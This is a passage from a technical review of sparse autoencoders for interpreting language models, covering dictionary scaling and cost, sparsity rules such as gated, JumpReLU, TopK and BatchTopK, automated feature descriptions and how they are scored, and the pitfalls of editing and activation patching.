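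A common final check, used in the founding studies, is to replace the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and measure how much worse the model predicts text. The same result can look very different depending on the scale. On the scale that Bricken and colleagues used, where deleting the residual stream counts as 0%, the GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2%. But deleting the residual stream ruins the model, so even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues prefer to compare the result with models trained with less computation. With the reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training computation.

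### The large dictionaries of 2024

Four projects in 2024 took the method from small models to large ones. The table sets them beside the small run of 2026.

| Model studied | Site | Latents per dictionary | Tokens per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B (small run, 2026) | Residual stream, layer 12 | 73,728 | 500 million |
| GPT-4 | Residual stream, five-sixths of the way through | Up to 16 million | 40 billion for the largest |
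| Claude 3 Sonnet | Residual stream, middle layer | 1, 4 and 34 million | Not stated |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B (Gemma Scope) | All three sites, every layer | 16,384 to 1 million | 4 to 16 billion |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Llama Scope) | All three sites, every layer | 32,768 and 131,072 | Not stated |

For both Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, researchers trained a few very wide dictionaries at a single layer. In the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. The OpenAI team had to split the largest GPT-4 dictionary into 512 parts across processors. They also wrote code that skips multiplications by inactive latents. Only the encoder's first pass still needs the full calculation, so in theory this can cut the arithmetic to a sixth.

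The Gemma and Llama projects were designed to cover their models broadly. Gemma Scope has more than 400 dictionaries, or over 2,000 counting versions at different sparsity levels, so that researchers could trace a computation from layer to layer. Training a dictionary with 131,072 latents took 45 milliseconds per batch on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, which works out to about a day for 8 billion tokens.

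### What OpenAI's scaling relations predict

Gao and colleagues also measured how the results change with size. For autoencoders on GPT-4 with m latents, k of them active, they fitted the formula below (rewritten here with rounded constants):

L(m, k) = 0.61 · k^0.26 · m^−(0.017 + 0.042 ln k) + 0.27 · k^−0.085

L is the share of the variance that the reconstruction misses after training converges. The first term shrinks as latents are added, and the second is a floor that doesn't depend on m. With k = 32, the floor is 0.20, and the formula gives 0.42 for 131,072 latents and 0.30 for 16.8 million. Making the dictionary 128 times wider therefore removes less than a third of the error. The floor may exist because part of each activation is noise that no dictionary can compress.

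Wider dictionaries also need more data. The number of tokens needed for convergence grew with the number of latents, m, as m^0.6 on GPT-2 and m^0.65 on GPT-4. At the GPT-4 rate, doubling the latents takes about 1.6 times as many tokens, and about 3.1 times as much computation if no multiplications are skipped. This trend can't continue forever, because the number of tokens each latent learns from would approach zero. Larger language models also needed more latents to reach the same error, and adding latents helped them less.

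Anthropic's team instead asked how to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computation. They found that as this amount increased, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. Gao and colleagues object to choosing a size this way because picking 32 latents out of 16 million conveys more information than picking 32 out of 131,072. A wider dictionary can therefore reach a lower error more easily, which doesn't show that its latents are better. Both sets of results date from 2024 and come from each company's own models, so they are at best a rough guide for newer ones.

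### Public collections since 2025

Most researchers can now download a dictionary instead of training one. The broadest recent collection is *Gemma Scope 2*, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025. It covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). Every layer has dictionaries with about 16,000 and 256,000 latents at each of the three sites, and four layers per model have residual-stream dictionaries with up to a million. The collection also includes related networks, such as transcoders, which predict an MLP block's output from its input. Google DeepMind (2025) put the total at more than 1 trillion trained parameters and about 110 petabytes of stored data. By then the team had made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority (Google DeepMind, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*).

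In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries for the chat versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B at all three sites in every layer, and for Qwen3-8B only in the residual stream of the first nine layers. In June 2026 they promised to release the weights "in the coming months". They also mention Qwen-Scope, a separate 2026 collection for the same model family.

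### Does it cost more than training the model?

Shu and colleagues say in their survey that training sparse autoencoders takes more computation overall than training the original model. They give no figures, but argue that the autoencoder for a layer has far more weights than the layer, which is often true. The 73,728-latent dictionary has about 340 million weights, while one layer of Gemma-2-2B has roughly 80 million.

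But the compute required also depends on the amount of data. Training a network takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. Google trained Gemma-2-2B, with its 2.6 billion weights, on 2 trillion tokens, using about 3.1 × 10²² operations. Training the small dictionary took about 10¹⁸ operations, and running Gemma over the text to collect activations added at most 2.6 × 10¹⁸. The total is less than 1/8,000 of the compute used to train Gemma.

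Training a full collection of dictionaries takes much more computation. Lieberum and colleagues report that Gemma Scope used over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so a fifth of its training is about 6.3 × 10²² operations. Training Gemma 2 9B, one of the models Gemma Scope covers, on 8 trillion tokens took about 4.3 × 10²³ operations. The whole collection therefore took about 15% as much computation as training Gemma 2 9B.

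Dictionary training took a larger share of compute, relative to training the model itself, for the smaller model. The published widths and token counts, with about five sparsity levels for each dictionary, imply roughly 1.4 × 10²² operations for Gemma-2-2B, nearly half the compute used to train the model. The same method gives about 10% for the 9B model. These estimates are rough, but their sum is close to the reported total.

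So the survey's claim is wrong for the one large collection with a published total, though it could hold for a larger one. Gemma Scope has million-latent dictionaries at only three layers of the 2B model. Training one at each of the three sites in all 26 layers, on 16 billion tokens each, would take about 3.6 × 10²² operations, slightly more than training the model itself took. The survey is right that cost keeps many researchers out, since few universities could afford a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

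Shu and colleagues add that every model needs its own dictionaries, which multiplies the training required, but this seems too strict for different versions of the same model. When the Llama Scope team applied their dictionaries to the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, they found no significant loss of quality except at the final layer. Substituting one middle-layer dictionary's reconstructions raised the prediction loss by 0.162 in the original model and 0.090 in the chat version, although the chat text may have been easier to predict from imperfect activations. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues made the chat dictionaries by briefly retraining the base models' dictionaries.

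## How have later versions changed the sparsity rule?

Most later versions try to remove the shrinkage that the standard recipe's penalty causes. When an activation is a single dictionary direction with true size a, the code that minimizes the loss (squared error plus penalty) is a − λ/2. With a = 2 and λ = 0.4, that code is 1.8, and its loss is 0.04 + 0.72 = 0.76. A code of 2 would reconstruct the activation perfectly, but its loss would be higher, at 0 + 0.80 = 0.80. The decoder can't compensate for the smaller code because its columns have a fixed length of 1.

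In this example every active latent loses the same amount, so shrinkage distorts weak features most. A feature of size 0.5 comes out as 0.3, which is 40% too small. Raising λ to get a sparser code increases the shrinkage.

To check for shrinkage in trained autoencoders, Gao and colleagues kept the decoder and the choice of active latents fixed and searched for the latent values that gave the best reconstruction. For autoencoders trained with the standard penalty, these values were larger on average than the ones the encoder had produced.

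The ReLU has a separate weakness. Because directions overlap, a latent's reading (its weighted sum plus bias) may be slightly positive even when its feature is absent. Say the reading is 2 when the feature is present and up to 0.3 when it is not. Lowering the bias by 0.3 removes the false readings but also reduces the 2 to 1.7. Most later versions address both problems by separating the choice of which latents are active from the estimate of how large they are.

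### Gated autoencoders

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, gave the encoder two sets of readings, one to choose latents and one to measure them:

g = W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate

u = W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag

z_j = ReLU(u_j) if g_j > 0, and 0 otherwise

Two full encoders would add half as many weights again to the autoencoder. To avoid this, each row of W_mag is the matching row of W_gate multiplied by one learned positive number. The loss has three terms:

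‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖ReLU(g)‖₁ + ‖x − x̂_gate‖²

The penalty now applies to g, which can shrink without making z smaller. A gate is either open or closed, so the first term gives no gradient for learning when to open it, and the penalty alone would tend to close the gates. The third term therefore makes the autoencoder also reconstruct the activation from ReLU(g), as x̂_gate. Training holds the decoder constant in this term so that the shrunken gate values don't distort the dictionary.

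The extra reconstruction can increase the computation for each update by as much as 50%, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues made the comparison fair by testing their gated autoencoders against standard ones with 50% more latents. The gated autoencoders showed almost no shrinkage, and at many sites in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B they needed about half as many active latents for the same quality of prediction.

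Shrinkage explained only a small part of the gated version's advantage. In a one-layer language model, the researchers froze the directions of a standard autoencoder and learned a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed little of the gap. The old penalty therefore seems to produce worse directions as well as smaller values. Gao and colleagues also corrected the values in their standard autoencoders, and this closed only part of the gap to their own method.

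### JumpReLU and the gradient of a step

Because the two sets of readings in a gated encoder share their directions, a single reading with a threshold can do the same job. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained such thresholds directly. Each latent has its own threshold θ_j, and the penalty is on the number of active latents, written ‖z‖₀:

z_j = u_j if u_j > θ_j, and 0 otherwise

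loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

In the one-direction example, the loss is a² if the latent is inactive and λ if it is active at its true size. The latent should therefore be active when a is greater than √λ, which is 0.63 for λ = 0.4. A feature of size 2 gets a code of exactly 2, since making an active latent smaller no longer reduces the penalty. Setting the threshold at 0.3 also removes the false readings and leaves the 2 unchanged.

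The difficulty is in learning the threshold. For any one input, a tiny change in θ_j almost never changes which latents are active, so the loss stays the same and its slope is zero. But the average loss over many inputs does change smoothly. Raising θ_j a little switches the latent off for the few inputs with readings just above the threshold. Each of them saves λ and has a different reconstruction error. The slope of the average loss is therefore

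(average added error − λ) × p_j(θ_j)

where p_j(θ_j) is how densely the latent's readings are packed at the threshold. If switching the latent off adds 0.3 to the error of a typical borderline input and λ is 0.4, the slope is negative, and training raises the threshold. If it adds 0.5, training lowers the threshold.

Training estimates this slope from the readings that fall in a narrow window around the threshold, 0.001 wide in these experiments. Inside the window, the software replaces the step's slope of zero with an artificial non-zero one, a method called a straight-through estimator. Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed that averaging these artificial slopes over a batch estimates the formula above. A narrower window makes the estimate noisier because it contains fewer readings, while a wider one makes it less accurate because it includes readings farther from the threshold. The other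 weights get no gradient from the count penalty, so they learn only to reconstruct.

### A fixed budget for each input or each batch

With JumpReLU, researchers still have to find the λ that gives the L0 they want. TopK lets them set it directly. Gao and colleagues took the rule from work by Makhzani and Frey in 2013. The encoder keeps the k largest readings and sets the rest to zero:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec))

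The main loss of a TopK autoencoder is ‖x − x̂‖², with no sparsity penalty. When Gao and colleagues repeated their shrinkage test on TopK autoencoders, the activation values that gave the best reconstruction were no larger on average than the encoder's.

The table shows TopK with k = 2 and JumpReLU with every threshold at 0.8, each applied to two inputs. The first input has the readings (2.1, 1.4, 0.9, 0.3, −1.7), and the second has readings half as large.

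| Rule | Code for the first input | Code for the fainter input |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (2.1, 1.4, 0.9, 0.3, 0) | (1.05, 0.7, 0.45, 0.15, 0) |
| TopK | (2.1, 1.4, 0, 0, 0) | (1.05, 0.7, 0, 0, 0) |
| JumpReLU | (2.1, 1.4, 0.9, 0, 0) | (1.05, 0, 0, 0, 0) |

Both rules use two latents per input on average. TopK drops the 0.9 from the first input but keeps the smaller 0.7 from the second, because it ranks readings only within each input. JumpReLU can also set a different threshold for each latent. If the second latent's threshold were 1.5, JumpReLU would drop the 1.4 from the first input and keep the 0.9.

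Gao and colleagues themselves thought a fixed number of active latents per token was probably suboptimal. They also found that a TopK autoencoder becomes specialised to its k, so reconstruction gets worse if many more than k latents are active after training. Training on a weighted sum of the losses at k and 4k fixes this, but makes results at k slightly worse.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, shared the budget across a batch. Training keeps the n × k largest readings in a batch of n inputs. If the two inputs above form a batch and k = 2, the four largest readings are 2.1, 1.4, 1.05 and 0.9. The first input gets three latents and the second gets one, the same as the JumpReLU result in the table.

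An input's code shouldn't depend on the other inputs in its batch, so after training the researchers switch to a fixed threshold. They set it by averaging the smallest value kept in each of many batches. The finished autoencoder is a JumpReLU autoencoder with one threshold for all latents. On real text, the number of active latents per token varied from 1 to more than 80. The lowest counts came from the token that marks the start of a text, where the activation contains little information.

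*Priors in Time* (2025) shows that a cap on the number of active latents works like a penalty on each active latent. TopK sets this penalty separately for each input, at the level that leaves exactly k latents active, while BatchTopK applies the same penalty to every input in a batch.

### Which version reconstructs best?

Most comparisons hold L0 equal and measure either the reconstruction error or the harm that the reconstructions do to the model's predictions.

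| Comparison | Model and site | L0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated and ReLU | Gemma-7B, residual stream, layer 20 | 2 to 200 | Gated gives better prediction |
| TopK and earlier versions | GPT-2 small, residual stream, layer 8 | A range | TopK gives the best prediction |
| JumpReLU, TopK and Gated | Gemma 2 9B, three sites in layers 9, 20 and 31 | A range | JumpReLU predicts better than Gated, and as well as TopK or slightly better |
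| BatchTopK and JumpReLU | GPT-2 small, residual stream, layer 8 | 16, 32, 64 | BatchTopK is better on both measures |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU | Gemma 2 2B, residual stream, layer 12 | 16, 32, 64 | BatchTopK has lower error at all three levels, but better prediction only at 16 |

BatchTopK also did better than TopK on both measures in Gemma 2 2B, and nearly always in GPT-2 small.

In every row, the version that did best was the one its testers had just proposed. The teams also used different models, dictionary sizes and amounts of training. The JumpReLU comparison on Gemma 2 9B used 8 billion tokens per autoencoder, while the BatchTopK comparisons used 1 billion. Matching L0 is also difficult, because researchers can set it exactly for TopK but can only approximate it for JumpReLU by adjusting λ. The newer rules consistently did better than a ReLU with the standard penalty, but the results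 don't establish a ranking among JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK.

Part of the advantage over the ReLU may also come from cutting off small values, which doesn't require a new training method. Gao and colleagues found that training a ReLU autoencoder with a weak penalty and applying TopK or a threshold afterwards sometimes worked better than training it with a stronger penalty.

The better reconstructions did not clearly make latents easier to understand. In the Gemma 2 9B study, five people rated 405 latents without knowing which version each came from, and the ratings were similar for Gated, TopK and JumpReLU. TopK and JumpReLU produced more latents than Gated that were active on over 10% of tokens. Such latents tend to be harder to interpret, but they were always fewer than 0.06% of the total.

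### Changing what the code must reconstruct

The mixed result on Gemma 2 2B shows that a smaller error in the activation doesn't always mean a smaller change in the model's output. The later layers may depend heavily on some directions and hardly at all on others. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, therefore trained autoencoders on the output itself. They insert the reconstruction into the model, run the remaining layers, and compare the resulting next-token probabilities ŷ with the original ones y:

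loss = KL(ŷ, y) + λ‖z‖₁

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The model's own weights stay fixed. This loss doesn't require x̂ to resemble x, so the reconstruction could produce the right output through different computations from the original model's. To discourage this, a second version adds to the loss the squared differences between the original and altered activations at every later layer.

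The table shows three autoencoders for layer 6 of GPT-2 small, each of which began training with 46,080 latents. The researchers picked them because they harm the model's predictions by similar amounts.

| Training | L0 | Increase in prediction loss | Latents still in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4 | 0.145 | 26,000 |
| Output only | 27.5 | 0.144 | 22,000 |
| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 0.125 | 15,000 |

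One objection is that these autoencoders train on almost the same quantity that the comparison measures. Braun and colleagues reply that the method is meant to explain the model's performance, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly. But the objection is partly justified for the output-only version. Its activations at later layers were much further from the original ones than the standard autoencoder's were, which suggests that it reached similar outputs through different computations. The second version largely avoided this problem. Both versions take 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as the standard recipe. The comparison was with ReLU autoencoders, so it doesn't show how much end-to-end training would improve BatchTopK or JumpReLU.

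Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, change the reconstruction target in another way. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, divided the dictionary into nested groups, each made up of the first m₁, m₂, … latents. Every group has to reconstruct the whole activation without help from later latents, and the loss adds up their errors:

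loss = Σᵢ ‖x − (D₁:ₘᵢ z₁:ₘᵢ + b_dec)‖²

Here D₁:ₘᵢ contains the first mᵢ columns of the dictionary, and z₁:ₘᵢ the first mᵢ entries of the code. The earliest latents appear in every term, so training pushes them towards directions that are useful on many inputs, while later latents can add detail.

Suppose all punctuation marks share a direction p, and commas add a perpendicular direction c, each with strength 1. An ordinary sparse dictionary can represent a comma with one latent that points along p + c, leaving its general punctuation latent inactive. This is feature absorption, which the nested loss is meant to reduce. If the first group contains only the punctuation latent, leaving it inactive on a comma gives that group a squared error of 2. Activating it at strength 1 reduces the error to 1, and a later latent can add c.

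Bussmann and colleagues trained a Matryoshka sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using BatchTopK to choose the active latents. It had 65,536 latents in five groups, the smallest with 2,048, and took around 50% longer to train than plain BatchTopK. At an L0 of 40, it explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for plain BatchTopK. At higher L0, the two harmed the model's predictions about equally. The researchers accept the small loss in reconstruction because the Matryoshka latents did better on other tests, such as removing one concept while leaving others alone.

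### Budgets that vary and codes with signs

Two proposals from 2025 change parts of the TopK rule, and researchers were still testing similar ideas in 2026. Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, set a different k for each input according to how complex the text is. They had GPT-4.1-mini score texts for complexity from 0 to 10 and trained a linear probe to predict the score c from the model's activation. A smooth curve then converts the score to a budget:

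k = k_min + (k_max − k_min) · σ(s · [(c − c_min)/(c_max − c_min) − ½])

σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and s controls how steeply the budget rises. With their limits of 20 and 320, a text halfway up the scale gets 170 latents.

Yao and colleagues report that their method has lower reconstruction error than seven other versions at equal sparsity, including BatchTopK and Matryoshka, across models from Pythia-70M to the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. But they trained on only the last token of each of 250,000 texts, or about 15 activations for each of the 16,384 latents. The advantage might not hold with the hundreds of millions of tokens that other projects use. They also report 394 active latents for a very complex text, although their formula allows at most 320 with the limits they give. The method keeps a small penalty on the latents' values, so it may still shrink them.

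BatchTopK varies the number of latents without complexity scores, so the probe is worth the extra work only if it adds some further benefit. *SoftSAE* (2026) also needs no scores, and learns how many latents to use for each input together with the dictionary. Its reconstruction is described only as competitive with strong alternatives, and it needs more computation.

AbsTopK allows latents to be negative. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, begin with a proof that connects the earlier rules. Suppose we want the code closest to a given list of readings, subject to a sparsity rule and with no negative entries. Penalising the sum of the values gives a shifted ReLU, penalising the number of active latents gives JumpReLU, and capping that number gives TopK. If we keep the cap but allow negative entries, the answer is to keep the k readings that are furthest from zero, with their signs:

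(2.1, 1.4, 0.9, 0.3, −1.7) → (2.1, 0, 0, 0, −1.7)

They justify allowing negative values by arguing that many concepts have two opposite ends. In one of their examples, a single latent is positive for "man" and negative for "woman". A code without negative values would need two latents pointing in opposite directions. But the two ends of a signed latent may be unrelated, in which case someone has to interpret two things instead of one.

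Studies disagree on whether AbsTopK reconstructs better than TopK. Zhu and colleagues found that AbsTopK had lower error than TopK and JumpReLU at most sparsity levels, in tests on GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. However, they set the JumpReLU thresholds by hand, so they didn't test the learned thresholds that are its main feature. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that TopK had lower error than AbsTopK on both real models it tested, one for language and one for vision, and suggests that differences in training may explain the disagreement. In the same paper, AbsTopK reconstructed better on synthetic data, and its dictionaries were more stable on the real models. Comparing the methods at equal L0 also isn't quite fair, because each signed latent can replace two ordinary ones, so a signed dictionary effectively has twice as many latents to choose from.

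### What researchers use now

Researchers have not settled on a single default. Google DeepMind used JumpReLU for Gemma Scope in 2024, while He and colleagues followed the TopK approach for Llama Scope. BatchTopK has since become a common choice for new dictionaries. *VFUSE* (2026), on virulence in proteins, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), on features that last over many tokens, both use it with a fixed threshold after training. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) combines BatchTopK with Matryoshka training, as Bussmann and colleagues did.

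BatchTopK's lead in reconstruction is small and inconsistent, so it is probably popular largely because it is convenient. Researchers can choose the average L0 in advance instead of doing trial runs with different values of λ. Matryoshka training is a reasonable addition for anyone who wants both broad and specific latents and can accept the extra training time. Researchers now use the ReLU with the standard penalty mainly as a baseline for newer methods.

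## How is a learned feature given a meaning, and how is the meaning tested?

Whichever sparsity rule researchers choose, training produces thousands of latents identified only by number. To work out what a latent stands for, researchers can look at what activates it or at how it affects the model's output. In their survey, Shu and colleagues call these input-based and output-based explanations.

### Descriptions from inputs and from outputs

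The input-based method is the more common one, and it works just as it does for neurons. Researchers collect the passages of text where the latent's value z_j is highest:

top inputs of latent j = the k texts with the largest max_t z_j(x_t)

A person or a language model describes what the passages that strongly activate a latent have in common. In Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, the phrase "a generous and gracious man" strongly activates a latent that Anthropic's team labelled "sycophantic praise".

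The output-based method starts from the decoder column d_j, because that is what an active latent adds to the activation. A language model picks its next token by giving every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. It computes the logits by rescaling the final residual stream (a step called LayerNorm) and multiplying it by a matrix W_U. Applying the same step directly to the decoder column gives

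w = W_U LayerNorm(d_j)

The highest entries of w belong to the tokens that the latent promotes, and the lowest to those it suppresses. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, had a language model turn the top and bottom 50 tokens into a description. This is very cheap, but it skips every layer between the dictionary and the output, and it works worse for early layers. A second method, TokenChange, keeps those layers. It fixes the latent at a high value c, runs the model on 32 random prompts, and averages the change in each token's logit:

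Δ_t = average of (logit_t with z_j = c) − (logit_t without the edit)

The two kinds of description can differ greatly. Gur-Arieh and colleagues present a latent that is active mainly in sentences about business and competition but promotes words about war. Neither description is good alone, but together they suggest that the latent helps the model produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

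They compared the input and output descriptions of 100 Gemma Scope latents, choosing only latents whose descriptions had both passed accuracy tests. The descriptions were similar for 41% of the latents. For 23% they covered different aspects that made sense together, for another 23% the output description was a more general version of the input description, and for 13% they had no clear connection.

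The researchers tested each description against both the inputs that activate the latent and the latent's effect on outputs. For the input test, a language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not, and the description passed if the first group activated it more on average. For the output test, the researchers amplified the latent while the model wrote text, did the same with two random latents, and asked a judge model which of the three sets of text fitted the description. On residual-stream latents in Gemma 2 2B, descriptions based on activating text passed the output test 49% of the time and those based on vocabulary projection 57%, compared with 33% for guessing. Descriptions based on activating text did better on the input test, at about 57%, and adding output information raised this to about 67%.

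Output descriptions can also suggest what might activate a latent that seems dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used them to write prompts for 1,850 such latents, and activated 62% of those in the residual stream but 9% of those at MLP sites. Most of the successful prompts had two tokens, a marker for the start of the text and one word that the latent promotes. Such prompts are unlike ordinary text, so many of these latents may still play no part in how the model normally processes text.

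### Having one model write the description and another test it

Nobody can read example texts for millions of latents, so researchers automate the job of describing them. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues ran models on 10 million tokens of text and chose 40 short passages for each latent. They marked the tokens where the latent was active and had Llama 3.1 70B write a description. They tested each description by having a scoring model use it to predict the latent's behaviour on other passages.

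In simulation, the test that Cunningham and colleagues used, a scoring model predicts the latent's value at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. Suppose the latent's values on "the trade war continued" are (0, 0, 3, 0), and the scoring model predicts (0, 0, 2, 1). The correlation is 0.87. In detection, the scoring model only has to decide whether a whole passage activates the latent, not which tokens are responsible. In fuzzing, a third test, the scoring model sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent.

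Detection and fuzzing cost less than a fifth as much as simulation, and the two can catch different mistakes. Suppose a latent responds to locks in computer code but is described as "the word *lock*". In fuzzing, that description would help a scoring model find the right token, but in detection it would also lead the model to predict activity in a passage about a door. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate 81 descriptions. The rank correlation between these ratings and the automated scores was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

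Descriptions written only from a latent's strongest activations tend to be specific and accurate for similar passages, but they miss many of the weaker activations. This problem doesn't show up in the scores if the test passages also come from the top of the range, which was common in earlier work. Paulo and colleagues therefore took ten test passages from each tenth of the latent's activity range, along with 100 passages where it was inactive. Descriptions written from examples across the whole range were better on average, though some were too broad to be useful.

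Even a well-designed test can give unstable scores for individual latents. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same latents repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as

variance between latents / (variance between latents + variance within a latent)

A reliability of 1 means that each latent always gets the same score. With a new random set of example passages, the reliability of simulation was about zero in both models studied, and the reliability of detection was 0.18 in one and 0.07 in the other. Rewording the description changed detection scores much less (reliability 0.82 and 0.93), but it changed fuzzing scores a lot (0.24 and 0.27). This counts against relying on fuzzing, even though it agrees with human ratings.

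Scores averaged over many latents were steadier. On Pythia-160M, mean detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four bodies of text. But the choice of text, examples, explaining model and wording together accounted for more of the variation than the type of autoencoder did, so small differences between published scores mean little unless the scoring procedures match. Van der Ben and colleagues drew their passages from only 320,000 tokens per body of text, about a thirtieth of what Paulo and colleagues used, which may have made the individual scores less reliable. Partly random dictionaries can also score highly, so a good score does not establish that a latent matches something the model learned.

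### Descriptions that are too broad

One way to improve an explanation of a latent is to test it on new text before accepting it. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a system in which GPT-5 proposes four explanations for a latent and writes sentences that should activate the latent if the explanations are right. The system then runs the sentences through the model under study and keeps, revises or drops each explanation according to the result. It can keep more than one if the latent responds to several things.

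Neuronpedia, a public website of latents and their descriptions, had described one unit in Qwen3-4B as responding to English negative contractions ending in "n't". The system tried "won't" and "don't", got no response, and narrowed the description to "can't". This unit came from a transcoder, but the method is the same. For a Gemma 2 2B latent described as being about locks in multithreaded code, the system confirmed that the latent responded to several programming languages and did not respond to a sentence about turning the lock on a door.

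On layer 23 of the open model GPT-OSS-20B, new text written from the system's descriptions activated the intended latent 67% of the time, compared with 12% for Neuronpedia's. Predictions of activity on existing text improved less, from 0.52 to 0.68 at that layer, and did not improve at one layer of Qwen3-4B. The first measure favours the system because it already generates text meant to activate the latent while it works. Han and colleagues also tested only ten latents per layer.

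In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tune the later layers of a language model to describe, in words, a decoder direction inserted into the model. Once trained, the system uses no example texts. They report that it works for latents it did not see in training and for separately trained dictionaries.

A description can be accurate and still fit many latents. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) re-examined labels that people had written for 722 latents in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M. There were only 235 different labels, and 82% of the latents shared theirs with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" was given to 101 latents. The annotators' notes show that some of these latents differ. For example, one is active in algebra and another in scientific writing.

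The figures probably overstate how often this would cause confusion. Many of the latents that share a label are in different layers or even different models, where nobody would expect a label to identify a single latent. The most common labels are also mostly about grammatical number, so the sample covers a narrow range of topics. But McCann is right that ordinary detection can't expose the problem, because it compares texts that activate a latent with other texts in general, not with texts that activate a similar latent.

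McCann proposes a discrimination score to fix this. For each similar latent, the judge compares a text that activates only the latent being described with a text that activates only the similar one. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the first text as the better match for the description. A description that fits both latents equally well would score about 0.5. McCann has not yet tried the score on real latents, and computing it would take roughly 32 times as many judgements as detection.

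### Editing a latent

Some latents are easier to understand by changing them than by reading the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words about reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6, because the texts that activate it share little except that a word about reputation is likely to come next. They tested descriptions of such latents by measuring how much easier a description is to predict after reading text that the model wrote with the latent amplified:

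score = average log p(description | edited text) − average log p(description | normal text)

Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test. A poor score on input-based tests therefore doesn't always mean a latent has no clear meaning.

An edit changes the code from z to a new code z′. Replacing the activation with the decoded result, Dz′ + b_dec, applies the edit but also removes everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. In Pythia-70M, unedited reconstructions alone raised perplexity from 25 to 40. If switching off a latent as well raised perplexity to 41, nearly all of the apparent effect would come from the autoencoder's errors.

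The remedy is to add the original error, e = x − x̂, back to the edited reconstruction:

x′ = Dz′ + b_dec + e = x + D(z′ − z)

With no edit, z′ equals z and the activation does not change. Switching off latent j subtracts z_j d_j, and raising it by a adds a·d_j. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, also tried turning latents down only partly and found that this gave more precise control over a concept than editing the model's own neurons.

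Even when the error is kept, the edited activation may be one the model would never produce. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend using values that the latent takes on real text and comparing the result with that of a random edit of the same size. They also suggest checking for effects on unrelated behaviour.

### A patch that works for the wrong reason

A more demanding test, activation patching, copies part of an activation from one input to another. To copy only the part along a direction v of length 1 from input A to input B, researchers compute

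x_B′ = x_B + v(v·x_A − v·x_B)

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that the model can then respond to B as it would to A even if v is not where it stores the difference. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a version of their argument that is small enough to check by hand.

Suppose an activation has three coordinates, and the network's output is the second plus the third. Input A gives x_A = (2, 0, 1) and an output of 1. Input B gives x_B = (0, 0, 0) and an output of 0. We patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. Then v·x_A = √2 and v·x_B = 0, so

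x_B′ = √2 · (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (1, 1, 0)

The output is now 1 + 0 = 1, the same as for A. But without patching, the network's output of 1 comes from the third coordinate, which the patch left at 0. Patching along v takes the difference between the inputs in the first coordinate, which affects nothing later in the network, and writes half of it into the second, which can change the output but is 0 for both inputs. This creates a route that the network was not using.

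Testing the coordinates of v separately reveals the problem. Copying only the first coordinate gives (2, 0, 0) and leaves the output at 0. Copying only the second changes nothing. Copying only the third gives (0, 0, 1) and raises the output to 1.

Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction between natural and artificial routes depends on the choice of axes in their toy network, where the misleading direction can play the role of the natural one after the axes are rotated. In a real transformer, though, such a rotation would have to mix activations from separate components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

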